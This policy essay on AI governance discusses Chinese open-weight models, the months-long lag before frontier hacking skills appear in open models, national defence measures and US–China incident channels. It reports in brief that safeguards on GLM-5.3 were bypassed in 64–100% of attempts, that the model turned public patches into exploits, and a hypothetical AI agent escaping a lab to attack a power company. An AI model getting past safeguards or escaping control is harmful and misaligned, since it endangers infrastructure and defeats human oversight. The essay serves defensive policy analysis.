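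Nothing like the proposed organisation exists at the end of 2026. Governments have instead developed checks inside their own borders. China makes companies register some services before launch. The US government has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, but they are voluntary and give it no general right to refuse a model. California is building up a supply of auditors. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes one state law that creates government-approved auditors whom companies may hire, with criteria due in May 2027, and another that sets up a register of AI auditors from 2029. Neither law requires AI developers to be audited. An international certifier would need people with auditing skills, so this work could help it later, but these are checks on companies and reveal little about how well a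 government does its job.

### Files that pass no customs post

Import rules are least effective against open-weight models, because anyone can copy the files without a seller, a shipment or a contract. The 2026 American debate over Chinese models is the best available example, since the government had a strong motive to keep them out and the legal power to try.

The argument over restricting Chinese AI models intensified in July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3 and as American companies were turning to cheaper Chinese models. US officials considered procurement restrictions, security warnings and regulatory pressure. The year before, the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which restricts dealings with named foreign organisations. In *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), published by the state-run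 *Global Times*, Chinese experts predicted that restrictions would expose American weaknesses without stopping China's progress. The newspaper obviously favours China's side, but some American supporters of competition were also worried about restrictions.

Washington did not ban Chinese open-weight models outright, and by mid-October it had put none of the Chinese model makers on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). It relied on procurement bans and support for American alternatives. Anthropic changed its service to make distillation harder, for example by stopping users from editing a conversation's history to extract the model's reasoning. In September, Congress had advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to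 give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

In November, Reuters reported that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed a milder measure, which would require companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. It would apply to Airbnb, which uses Qwen in its customer service agent. The aim was to discourage use of the models without a ban that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support.

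How much disclosure or a ban would help depends on which danger officials have in mind. If they worry that American companies will come to depend on Chinese suppliers, disclosure might help, because Airbnb cares about its reputation, and a ban would help more. Airbnb says it uses only a few Chinese models and runs them through American providers, which largely answers the worry that data will reach China. But a hidden flaw in a model would remain wherever the servers are, as the Republican congressman John Moolenaar pointed out. Neither disclosure nor a ban does much about criminals who remove a model's refusals.

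Even a willing company may not know what to disclose. Cursor, an American coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, a Chinese model. Its engineers presumably changed the model a great deal, and the next version might be even further from the original. Regulators would have to decide how much retraining makes a Chinese model American, and companies near the line would have an incentive to retrain just enough to cross it. The government has had trouble tracking its own use of Chinese models. One federal website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations, although the FBI had accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's technology.

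Commercial interests also complicate the dispute. Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that the big American laboratories are warning about risk just as cheaper Chinese models erode their advantage. The warnings could still be correct, but a government that restricts open-weight models for safety reasons would be more convincing if it applied the same test to American ones, such as Nvidia's Nemotron and Meta's Muse Glimmer.

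A government keeps some power over the places where people run a copied model. Cloud companies can refuse to host it, app stores can remove products built on it, and public bodies can decline to buy them. Large-scale use also needs a lot of chips, so Khawam's chokepoints still exist after publication, at a later stage. The smaller the model and the fewer copies someone needs, the less these measures achieve. A bank would find it difficult to serve ten million customers with a banned model, but a person who needs one copy for one attack could run it on a rented server abroad, or on a home computer if the model is small enough.

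## Preparing at home for systems built elsewhere

Most governments have little influence over how companies build frontier models. They have no frontier developer to regulate and no chips to withhold, and a developer could leave their market without losing much. Even the EU is partly in this position. In *The closing window for AI governance*, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) points out that most frontier AI comes from elsewhere but still profoundly affects European societies. Governments in this position can still reduce the damage foreign models do in their own countries, and they usually have some warning.

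### The adaptation buffer

A dangerous capability usually appears first in a few expensive, closely guarded models and only later in models that anyone can download. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain why in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. As chips and training methods improve, every developer can train a better model on the same budget, and more developers can afford to train a model to any given standard. The largest investor reaches a capability first, and developers with moderate budgets reach it later, when the largest investor already has a better model.

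If the cost of reaching a fixed standard falls by a factor of *g* each year, a developer with 1/*n* of the leader's budget will reach it log *n* / log *g* years later. CFG cites an estimate that training methods alone become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the budget would be about 2.1 years behind. This roughly fits the case of OpenAI's GPT-3, which cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in compute to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that, as Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) recount in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. Delays are now much shorter than two years, presumably because followers also copy published methods and train on the leaders' outputs.

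In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner called the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability the "adaptation buffer." During that time, governments know roughly what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

Toner was arguing against proposals to keep dangerous models out of criminals' hands indefinitely. A government can track how close companies are to AGI by watching the few largest training runs. But the skill needed for an AI-assisted attack on its power grid is fixed, and models with that skill get cheaper to build every year. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land.

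She suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can keep their newest models private for a while, or researchers can get better at forecasting dangerous capabilities, so that preparation starts sooner. A country without a frontier developer can't do much about the first, but it can act on other people's forecasts.

### From Claude Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

The clearest example so far is the ability to find a software flaw and write a working attack on it without human help. Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind Project Glasswing, was the first that could do this at a sophisticated level. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*).

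On 14 August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model trained in security skills. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai warned the model was so good at hacking that it would hold back the weights for two weeks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai used the time to test the model with vetted security partners, then published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use them. If it kept to its schedule, the weights came out around 28 August, 143 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview. That would make the buffer a little under five months, about a tenth of which came from Z.ai's delay.

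Whether GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview depends on the test. In Anthropic's comparison, reported in Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026), GLM-5.3 produced a working attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On Epoch AI's index of hacking skill, GLM-5.3 scored where the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Counting back from August gives January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so by that measure no open model had yet matched it. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed only 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks, the best result it had seen from an openly available model but still behind the leading models (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). GLM-5.3 seems to have caught up on writing single attacks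 sooner than on carrying out long ones.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) both recently compared open-weight models with earlier closed ones and also found a buffer of months, not years.

| Who measured | What they compared | Open-weight lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Hacking skills, models released January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
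| AISI | Hacking skills, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4–7 months |
| CAISI | Hacking skills, GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 4 months |
| CAISI | Overall ability, GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking skills, GLM-5.3, August 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | Overall ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 64 days |

The British figures come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and the American ones from CAISI (2026). CAISI's lags follow from the release dates of the models it judged similar. Raschka's 64 days is the lag on the day Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because closed models had been out longer and no better open one had appeared. The 64-day figure is the right one for planning, since it is how long defenders had before an open model matched the closed one's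 score.

These lags apply only to the skills tested, and AISI cautions against inferring from its hacking results how far open models trail in other skills. In biology, the buffer may have started earlier. Toner thought in 2025 that there were already clear forecasts of models that could help novices make known pathogens, and that work on countermeasures should start.

A government should probably plan for the shortest credible buffer, which for hacking is about four months, because a late defence can be far worse than an early one. If a ministry takes one month to learn of a new capability, two months to approve spending and three months to replace vulnerable systems, it will finish two months late. Work that takes longer than the buffer, such as hiring security staff or replacing old hospital software, has to start before anyone knows exactly which model will make it urgent.

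### Avoiding, defending against and repairing harm

Bernardi and colleagues describe five steps by which AI causes harm: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use does some initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Rules for developers act on the first two steps. Societal adaptation, as the researchers call it, acts on the last three and takes as given which capabilities exist and who has them. A country that imports its AI mostly has to take these as given anyway.

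Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into avoiding the harmful use, defending against it and remedying its effects. The table applies this to criminals who use a downloaded model to break into a hospital's computers and lock its records. Some of the measures come from their example of attacks on critical infrastructure, and the rest are inferences from that example.

| Stage | What the country tries to do | Measures |
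|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Make attacks harder to attempt or riskier for the attacker | Agreements with other countries to prosecute hackers; early detection of intruders |
| Defend | Stop attempts from succeeding | AI tools that find and repair flaws; fast updates; sharing warnings between hospitals |
| Remedy | Limit the damage from successful attacks | Offline copies of records; practice in working on paper; compensation; plans for fast repair |

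Modest measures at all three stages can together offset a large rise in attacks. Suppose criminals make 100 serious attempts a year on a country's hospitals, 10% succeed and each success costs €2 million. The yearly loss is €20 million. If AI triples the number of attempts, the loss rises to €60 million. If the country then cuts the number of attempts, the success rate and the cost per success by 30% each, the loss falls to 60 × 0.7<sup>3</sup>, or about €21 million, close to the original €20 million. If AI also made each attempt more likely to succeed, the country would have to do more.

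Defence has become measurably harder in one respect. Mozilla publishes the code for security fixes to its Firefox browser before the update reaches users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used GLM-5.3 to work out the underlying flaws from these fixes. It produced working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 of compute each. Once a victim loaded a web page, the attacker could have read files and stolen saved passwords.

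A hospital in Kampala can't make Mozilla release updates sooner, but it can install them the day they arrive. Its government can set deadlines for public bodies to install them and favour suppliers that ship repairs quickly. The hospital remains exposed until an update exists, so it also needs measures from the last row of the table. Offline records work whether the attacker used GLM-5.3, a stolen password or a model that nobody has tested yet.

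### Testing models and recording incidents

Bernardi and colleagues call a society resilient if it can keep repeating three steps: identify a risk, choose a response, and carry out the response and check that it worked. The first step requires people who can test models. Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of a government agency for information technology, published its own evaluation of GLM-5.3 on 30 October. It found that the model was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). By then GLM-5.3 had been free to download for about two months, so the evaluation could help Japanese defenders decide what to repair next, but it came too late to help them prepare before attackers had access to the model.

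Anyone can test an open-weight model without asking its developer. A testing institute needs the company's permission to test a closed model before release, and Britain has found that this permission can lapse. A country with a small testing budget could therefore start with open-weight models, which are also the ones that criminals there can run without supervision.

The compute for such tests is cheap. In one AISI test, a model tries to break into a simulated company network, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. A long run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI averaged ten runs per model, so repeating the exercise with GLM-5.2 would cost less than $500. The people who build the networks and interpret the results cost much more, so neighbouring countries might share them.

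A small country would learn more by testing what other countries are unlikely to check than by repeating AISI's general tests. For example, it could test whether a model can break into the payroll software its ministries use, or whether the model refuses dangerous requests in the local language as reliably as in English. AISI's simulated networks had no defenders, so a ministry could make its test more realistic by having its own security staff defend against the attack.

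Incident reports are the other source of information. Bernardi and colleagues recommend that governments set up reporting systems and protect whistleblowers, but warn that harm can be hard to trace to AI because its role is often indirect. A hospital locked out of its records usually can't tell whether the attacker used a model, or which one. A country without frontier developers could at least require the hospitals, banks and power companies under its authority to report attacks in a common format. Investigators could then look for signs of automation, such as attacks on many organisations through the same flaw within hours of a fix being released.

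The dispute over GLM-5.3 shows why such records would be useful. More than a month after the model's release, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that no serious attack had been publicly attributed to it. Blanco reports that Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open-weight models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but attackers hide their tools and few countries systematically ask victims about them.

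### Defenders' access to the strongest models

The buffer helps defenders most when they can use the new model and attackers can't, as was the case for Project Glasswing's partners. Anthropic and OpenAI now require organisations to register before they can use the models that are best at exploiting software flaws.

Foreign institutions fared worse than American ones in 2026. The June export order cut foreign users off from Anthropic's newest models, and the first organisations that Washington readmitted were all American. By the time the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got access to Mythos 5 in September, anyone could already download GLM-5.3. The access was still useful because Mythos 5 is the stronger model. But defenders without earlier access had run out of time to prepare for the capability Anthropic announced in April before it became widely available.

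Z.ai treated foreign defenders more equally, since hospitals in Europe and Africa could download GLM-5.3 as soon as anyone else could. Criminals could download it at the same time, so the only defenders with a head start were the partners who had two weeks of early access.

A government can try to arrange access before the next such model appears. It could name a national team for the developer to vet in advance, and agree on what that team may share with hospitals and power companies. The developer's government could still override the agreement, so signing agreements with developers in more than one country makes sense. A country that can't get early access could ask partners that have it to report flaws they find in software its public services use. This would give it much of the benefit of access.

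Defenders can also use open-weight models, as Hugging Face did in July. Cisco has released Antares, a family of open-weight models that search code for flaws, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. When attackers and defenders have the same model, the defender's remaining advantage is knowing its own systems, provided it has an up-to-date list of what it runs.

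### Suppliers that a country can replace

Depending on a foreign supplier can do harm even if the model is safe. CFG notes that large technology companies have repeatedly threatened to withdraw services from whole regions as a bargaining tactic, and it expects AI companies to do so more often. A supplier may also fail, raise its prices, retire a model or receive an order from its own government.

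A public body could start by working out how long it can manage without each AI service. A tourist office could go a month without its translation tool, with some inconvenience to staff, but a hospital whose triage system stops needs a replacement within hours. It makes sense to pay for reserve suppliers only for services that must be replaced quickly.

Open-weight models suit this kind of preparation because nobody can withdraw them, and they may also be good enough. On the index Raschka uses, the best open-weight model scored 337 in early December and the best closed one 368, so a public body that switched to the open one would get roughly the quality of a few months earlier. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and published its weights, data and training code. It also describes a model in East Africa that diagnoses disease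 in cassava leaves on a farmer's phone without a signal. Neither project needs a frontier model or a foreign company's continued cooperation.

A reserve model is useful only if it will run when needed. If a ministry keeps a copy of Kimi but plans to run it on a rented American server, an order from Washington could still stop it. Staff also need to know how to switch, and prompts and software written for one model often work badly with another. The ministry could find most of these problems by using the reserve model for one day a year, much as hospitals test their backup generators. A reserve model also needs the same safety checks as the main one. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) used simple techniques to get round the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which makes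 GLM-5.3, but anyone can repeat the test on the published weights.

### Support for people who lose work

When foreign clients adopt AI that replaces a country's workers, its government has little chance of avoiding the harm and can mostly only remedy it. Bernardi and colleagues mention that compensation could in principle exceed what people earned before. They also warn that a major disruption could cause instability that is harder to deal with than the first stages of automation, which is a reason to start early.

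When AI displaces workers in a country that exports services, the government's costs rise just as its tax revenue falls. Suppose 50,000 people work in a country's call centres and a fifth lose their jobs in one year. Supporting them for six months at $300 a month each would cost $18 million. The country can afford that if it has saved a small share of the industry's taxes beforehand, but it may struggle if it has to borrow in the same year that its export income drops. Paying for retraining is riskier than giving people cash, since nobody knows which jobs will remain unaffected by AI for long. Rules that protect users elsewhere don't help much either. CFG notes that labour market disruption falls outside the scope of the EU's AI Act.

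### When preparation is not enough

The most serious objection is that some dangers would overwhelm any preparation. Toner accepts much of this and says she wouldn't like our chances if AI advanced so fast that several new kinds of attack, economic disruption and a possible loss of control all arrived within a few years. Her argument does not cover AI systems that escape human control, because people have long experience of dangerous tools in the wrong hands but none of machines more capable than they are.

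Bernardi and colleagues apply adaptation to one kind of loss of control, in which institutions gradually hand important decisions to AI. A country could require human approval for such decisions, audit them, and remove a system that performs badly. These measures might keep its courts and ministries under human control even if other countries gave up control of theirs. They would do very little against a superintelligent system that was resisting them.

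Preparation can also fail against ordinary criminals because they move faster. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says that a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, an expert also quoted by The Next Web, calls this overstated and notes that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital can't adapt that quickly. Papadatos is right about hospitals, so a country should favour protections that don't depend on the attacker's tactics, such as offline records. Delangue's point applies better to fixes in shared software.

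For a country that has no way to keep models from spreading, trying to do so is not a better plan than preparing at home. It would also be a heavy burden for governments that do have the means. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that nuclear nonproliferation took an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and that it was enforceable only because bombs need enriched uranium. Still, delaying a dangerous release by a few months is much easier than preventing it forever, and it gives every importing country more time to prepare.

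The other objection is that resilience excuses reckless developers. If hospitals are expected to defend themselves, a company can publish a dangerous model and blame the victims for being unprepared. In one of CFG's scenarios, small businesses pay AI companies for protection against attacks that the industry's releases made possible. Something similar could happen in reality, since companies that warn about models that can hack also sell defences against them.

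Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to rules for developers, much as adapting to climate change complements cutting emissions. Adaptation and regulation still compete for money and political attention. But Uganda's preparations are unlikely to make developers in California or Beijing more careless, since Uganda had little power to restrain them anyway. That risk is greater in the United States and China, where governments could restrain developers and might use resilience as an excuse not to.

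Importing countries can also keep pressing developers to bear the burdens they create, for example by funding repairs to widely used free software or by giving foreign defenders access to a model with strong hacking skills before publishing it. Z.ai showed that even a company that publishes its weights can wait two weeks before doing so. The company would lose some sales and attention by waiting longer, but a hospital that needs three months to replace its software would gain time it can't get any other way.

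## Agreements between countries on different paths

Governments need to cooperate on some problems even if their AI laws never converge. A country's hospitals can keep offline copies of their records without foreign help, but its government will learn that an AI agent has escaped from a laboratory abroad only if somebody there reports it. How much governments have to agree on depends on the problem.

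Full harmonisation means that countries adopt the same rules. Mutual recognition means that they accept each other's tests or certificates without adopting the same law. A narrow deal covers one or a few severe dangers and leaves everything else to each government. With a warning channel, governments promise only to tell each other quickly when something goes wrong. The table matches each form to the problems it seems to suit best.

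| Form of agreement | Problem it suits | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Full harmonisation | Companies moving to looser rules; incompatible technical formats | The differences themselves cause the harm |
| Mutual recognition | Several countries repeating the same test | It saves money if the countries trust each other's testers |
| Narrow deal | A danger that one country could cause for all | Rivals can accept one limit while disagreeing about the rest |
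| Warning channel | Accidents, especially those that look like attacks | It requires no shared law and costs very little |

Countries can harmonise whole laws only if they agree on what the laws are for. China's regulators make companies block political content that European law protects, so China and Europe cannot agree on a single law for chatbots. Technical details are easier to agree on. If Kenya and Uganda asked their banks to report AI-assisted attacks on the same form, investigators could see when one gang had hit both countries, and neither parliament would have to give up anything important.

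*Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (Park, 2023) proposes mutual recognition of AI testing. Each country's AI safety institute would test models against international standards, and the other institutes would accept the results. This works only if the institutes measure the same things, which is difficult when the EU applies one broad set of requirements to every high-risk system and the United States regulates particular uses. Park would group AI systems by task and give each group its own aims, such as safety for systems that act on their own, and fairness and explainability for systems that allocate loans or jobs.

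Under mutual recognition, where a pass in one country counts in all of them, a developer could choose the easiest tester. Suppose institutes in three countries would catch a dangerous model 90%, 80% and 50% of the time. If the model needs a pass from all three and their mistakes are independent, it gets through 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1% of the time. If it needs only one pass, the developer can go to the third institute, and the model gets through half the time. Real institutes would miss some of the same problems, so testing three times would help less than this. Still, it would be safer than mutual recognition for institutes to share their raw results and let each government draw its own conclusions.

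Countries can also stop trusting a partner's tests. The EU and the United States normally accept much of each other's work on aircraft safety. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019, the European regulator carried out its own review before letting the plane fly again.

A narrow deal suits dangers such as an AI system escaping human control, but it can still be hard to reach. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a halt that concerns one danger, yet it would require the United States and China to give up what they are competing for. Some promises are also harder to check than others. Inspectors could look for a large training run, which needs a data centre and a lot of electricity, but they would have much more trouble finding out whether a military officer had really thought about a target picked by an AI system.

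### What the United States and China have agreed

In July 2026 the United States and China were planning their first AI talks under the Trump administration, after their presidents had discussed AI at a summit in May, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Xi's state visit to the United States in September produced two agreements on AI. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a channel between the governments for AI incidents. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House used almost the same words, but wrote "super intelligence" instead of AI and said the exchange would happen "by" November.

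Each government described the channel in a single sentence, without defining an incident, naming the officials who would answer, or setting a deadline for replying. These details matter because AI agents act quickly. Suppose a Chinese company's agent broke out of a test and attacked an American power company's computers. Officials in Washington would see an attack from China and might have only hours to decide whether anyone had ordered it. A call from Beijing could explain what had happened and help them stop the agent, but only if the company had already told Beijing. A channel between governments therefore depends on how fast companies must report incidents at home, and even California's 24-hour deadline for imminent threats could be too slow.

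Governments also close such channels when relations worsen. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China cancelled talks between senior military commanders, and the two sides restored them only after a summit in November 2023. The AI talks could be similarly vulnerable. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai cites a Reuters report that the two countries' trade negotiators now mainly coordinate the AI agenda, whereas the first round followed a diplomatic and scientific track. Trade negotiators meet often, which helps, but a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt warnings about accidents. Giving the incident channel its own staff would be safer.

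Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). An officer could arguably meet this requirement by approving a thousand AI-selected targets in a day, with less than a minute and a half for each.

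The leaders remained far apart on civilian AI. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for the technology to stay under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Disputes over AI chips and export controls also continued (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Nothing the two governments have announced limits what a company in either country may train or release.

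The incident channel between the United States and China would be useful even if no other country joined, because the two countries do nearly all frontier training. It would not cover an accident that began elsewhere, for example with a copied open-weight model in Brazil. The channel would end if either country withdrew.

### One central institution or many

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) use the history of trade and environmental treaties to ask whether one international body should govern AI. A single body can be powerful enough to influence negotiations elsewhere. Negotiators of environmental treaties, for example, avoid trade measures for fear of breaking World Trade Organization rules. When governance is split between bodies, they can work against each other. From 1987 the treaty protecting the ozone layer encouraged the use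 of HFCs, which are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took decades to resolve the conflict with climate policy. Taking part in one body also costs less than taking part in several, which matters to countries and charities that can't send people to many separate meetings.

The main argument against centralisation is that it is slow. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. The trade round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to cut tariffs by 38%. These negotiations were long compared with an adaptation buffer of a few months.

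A badly designed central body might also be hard to replace, which Cihon and colleagues called "a fate worse than fragmentation". They concluded that the design details mattered most. In the meantime, they wanted researchers to monitor whether existing bodies contradicted each other, coordinated, and filled gaps on their own.

Calls for a central international body for AI have continued. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the leaders of OpenAI have both suggested something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), whose two leaders work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge, recommends a system centred on the UN. It argues that no country can escape risks that cross borders or contain them with its own rules. It also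 reports that recorded AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. Greater press attention to AI probably explains part of the increase.

The UN would give poorer countries a voice they lack in Washington or Beijing. But it can't make the United States take part, and President Trump's remarks in Shenzhen suggest that he would refuse binding rules. A system without the United States would leave out most of the world's AI compute.

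*Network architecture for global AI policy*, a Brookings commentary by Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), argues that centralising global AI policy would be premature. They prefer overlapping groups of governments, companies and experts, and compare this with the internet, which works without a central governing body. If one group stalls, another can continue, and governments can see which approaches succeed. Kerry and colleagues concede that the internet is also a warning, because harmful content spread through it and engineers had to add security afterwards.

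Networks let the most important participants do as they like. A network can share a test method with a developer, but it can't make the developer run the test. Networks also favour countries with large staffs. If every country keeps in touch with every other, ten countries need 45 relationships and the UN's 193 members would need 18,528, so a ministry with two AI specialists will miss most of the meetings.

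In *Pragmatic pluralism*, Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025) analysed 327 documents that four international forums published between 2015 and 2024. The forums were APEC, which promotes trade around the Pacific, the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN, the African Union and the G20 group of large economies. All four emphasised the same ten themes, including education, work and climate policy. They dealt with shared problems in different ways, which the researchers call "functional equivalence". To reduce bias, for example, APEC favours supervised trials of new products, while the African Union wants data that represent African cultures. In this view, countries can work together as long as their rules serve the same purpose.

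That is a persuasive argument against waiting for identical laws, but the evidence for it is limited. Documents show what officials want, but showing that two methods work equally well would require data on actual bias. The claim that a "global majority" is choosing a third path also needs qualifying, because it relies partly on APEC's 62% share of world output, and APEC includes both the United States and China.

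Functional equivalence also works better for local harms than for harms that cross borders. Two countries can each reduce bias in lending in their own way, but if one country's method of controlling a superintelligent system fails, everyone is in danger.

Regional blocs might turn shared aims into binding rules. *The quiet regionalisation of AI governance*, a September 2026 essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that these blocs move faster than global bodies because they have fewer members with more similar views. It recommends putting AI rules into trade agreements, so that a country that breaks them loses trade benefits. A digital trade agreement between Singapore and Australia already has binding terms on data flows, and ASEAN is adding AI provisions to its own digital economy agreement. The essay acknowledges that strong members can dominate a bloc and that different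 regional standards can raise companies' costs. Shared technical benchmarks would reduce those costs.

ASEAN is a difficult example for this argument. An earlier Lowy Institute analysis notes that ASEAN's approach to AI is voluntary and that it has limited enforcement power. Its members' AI rules are also diverging. Vietnam's binding AI law began to take effect in March 2026, while Brunei, Malaysia and Singapore have voluntary frameworks, according to Fulcrum, a Singaporean website on Southeast Asian affairs. ASEAN decides by consensus, and the Lowy Institute's *Singapore's job as ASEAN chair* (2026) calls for a rule on who may act when members can't agree in time. Even a faster ASEAN would have no frontier developers to regulate. It could protect its own users and bargain over access to its market, but it would have no authority over a dangerous experiment in California or Beijing.

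The best structure for an agreement probably depends on the task. For accident warnings, a single list of contacts is better than five competing ones. Testing benefits from several independent institutes, because one may catch what another misses. A limit on frontier training would need an inspectorate that both the United States and China trusted, and a regional bloc or loose network would be a poor substitute.

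### What other bodies oblige countries to do

Most international AI bodies can't order a government to do anything. The table covers the main arrangements except the US–China talks. Its last two columns are judgements.

| Arrangement | What it obliges members to do | If a capable country stays out | If a capable member leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Nothing; members share methods and run joint tests by choice | Members can still test its open-weight models | Members may find it harder to test its closed models |
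| UN scientific panel and global dialogue | Nothing; experts summarise evidence and governments discuss it | Its officials can still read the reports | The reports carry less weight there |
| G20 declarations | Nothing in law | The shared minimum says little about that country's AI | The others lose a regular meeting with it |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, if they ratify it | Residents of member countries keep their protection | That country's residents may lose protection |
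| ASEAN's AI frameworks | Very little so far | Local rules still protect local users | The others can continue |

The network of safety institutes would lose the most if the United States left. The United States launched it in November 2024 with nine other members, including the EU, Japan, Singapore and Kenya. China was not among them, but scientists at Beijing's safety institute could exchange test methods with member institutes without a treaty. Members still need a company's permission to test a closed model before release, unless a national law gives them access.

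The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance in 2025. The panel has no power to inspect laboratories, but it could be useful to a government without its own experts because it gives all governments the same summary of the evidence.

The G20 includes both the United States and China, and Turobov and colleagues value it as a place where rivals agree on minimum standards. It has no permanent staff to check whether members keep their commitments, so its statements serve mainly as a standard that domestic critics can hold their governments to.

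The Council of Europe's convention is the only treaty in the table. Its benefits fall mostly within the countries that join, so it still works well if others stay out. For the same reason, it does little about dangers that cross borders.

### Weaker deals with more members

A strict agreement tends to attract fewer countries, and a mild one achieves less per country. Cihon and colleagues use the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change as a warning. Negotiators weakened its legal obligations so that the US president could join without Senate approval. The United States then left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in 2026, while the weaker terms stayed in place for all members.

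Suppose three countries have yearly risks of causing a disaster of 3%, 2% and 1%, for a combined risk of about 6%. Each member would halve its risk under a strict deal, or cut it by a tenth under a mild one.

| Deal | Who takes part | Total yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody | 6.0% |
| Mild | All three | 5.4% |
| Mild | All except the riskiest, which has left | 5.7% |
| Strict | All except the riskiest | 4.5% |
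| Strict | Only the least risky | 5.5% |

With these numbers, two countries are better off with a strict deal between themselves than with a mild one that includes the riskiest country, and their deal loses nothing if that country changes its mind. But if the second country also refuses the strict deal, the mild deal is slightly better. The comparison also assumes that no risky work moves to the country outside the deal and that its government doesn't speed up in response. If the countries' risks overlapped heavily, any deal without the riskiest country would achieve much less.

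A treaty can guard against low membership by taking effect only after enough countries have joined. This reassures a government that it won't carry the burden alone, but it also lets large countries block the treaty by staying out. The Kyoto Protocol could not take effect until it had been ratified by industrialised countries that produced 55% of that group's emissions. After the United States refused to ratify it, the treaty could take effect only if Russia joined, which it did in 2004. An AI treaty that required members with 55% of the world's compute could not take effect without the United States, since all the other countries together have only 28%.

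### Small coalitions that grow

Kerry and colleagues suggest building agreements in concentric circles, starting with a core of countries that have to agree first. For military AI, the core would be the United States and China, because no wider consensus is possible without them. The core differs for other subjects. For example, Japan, Britain and Kenya could agree now on a common form for reporting AI incidents without consulting the United States or China.

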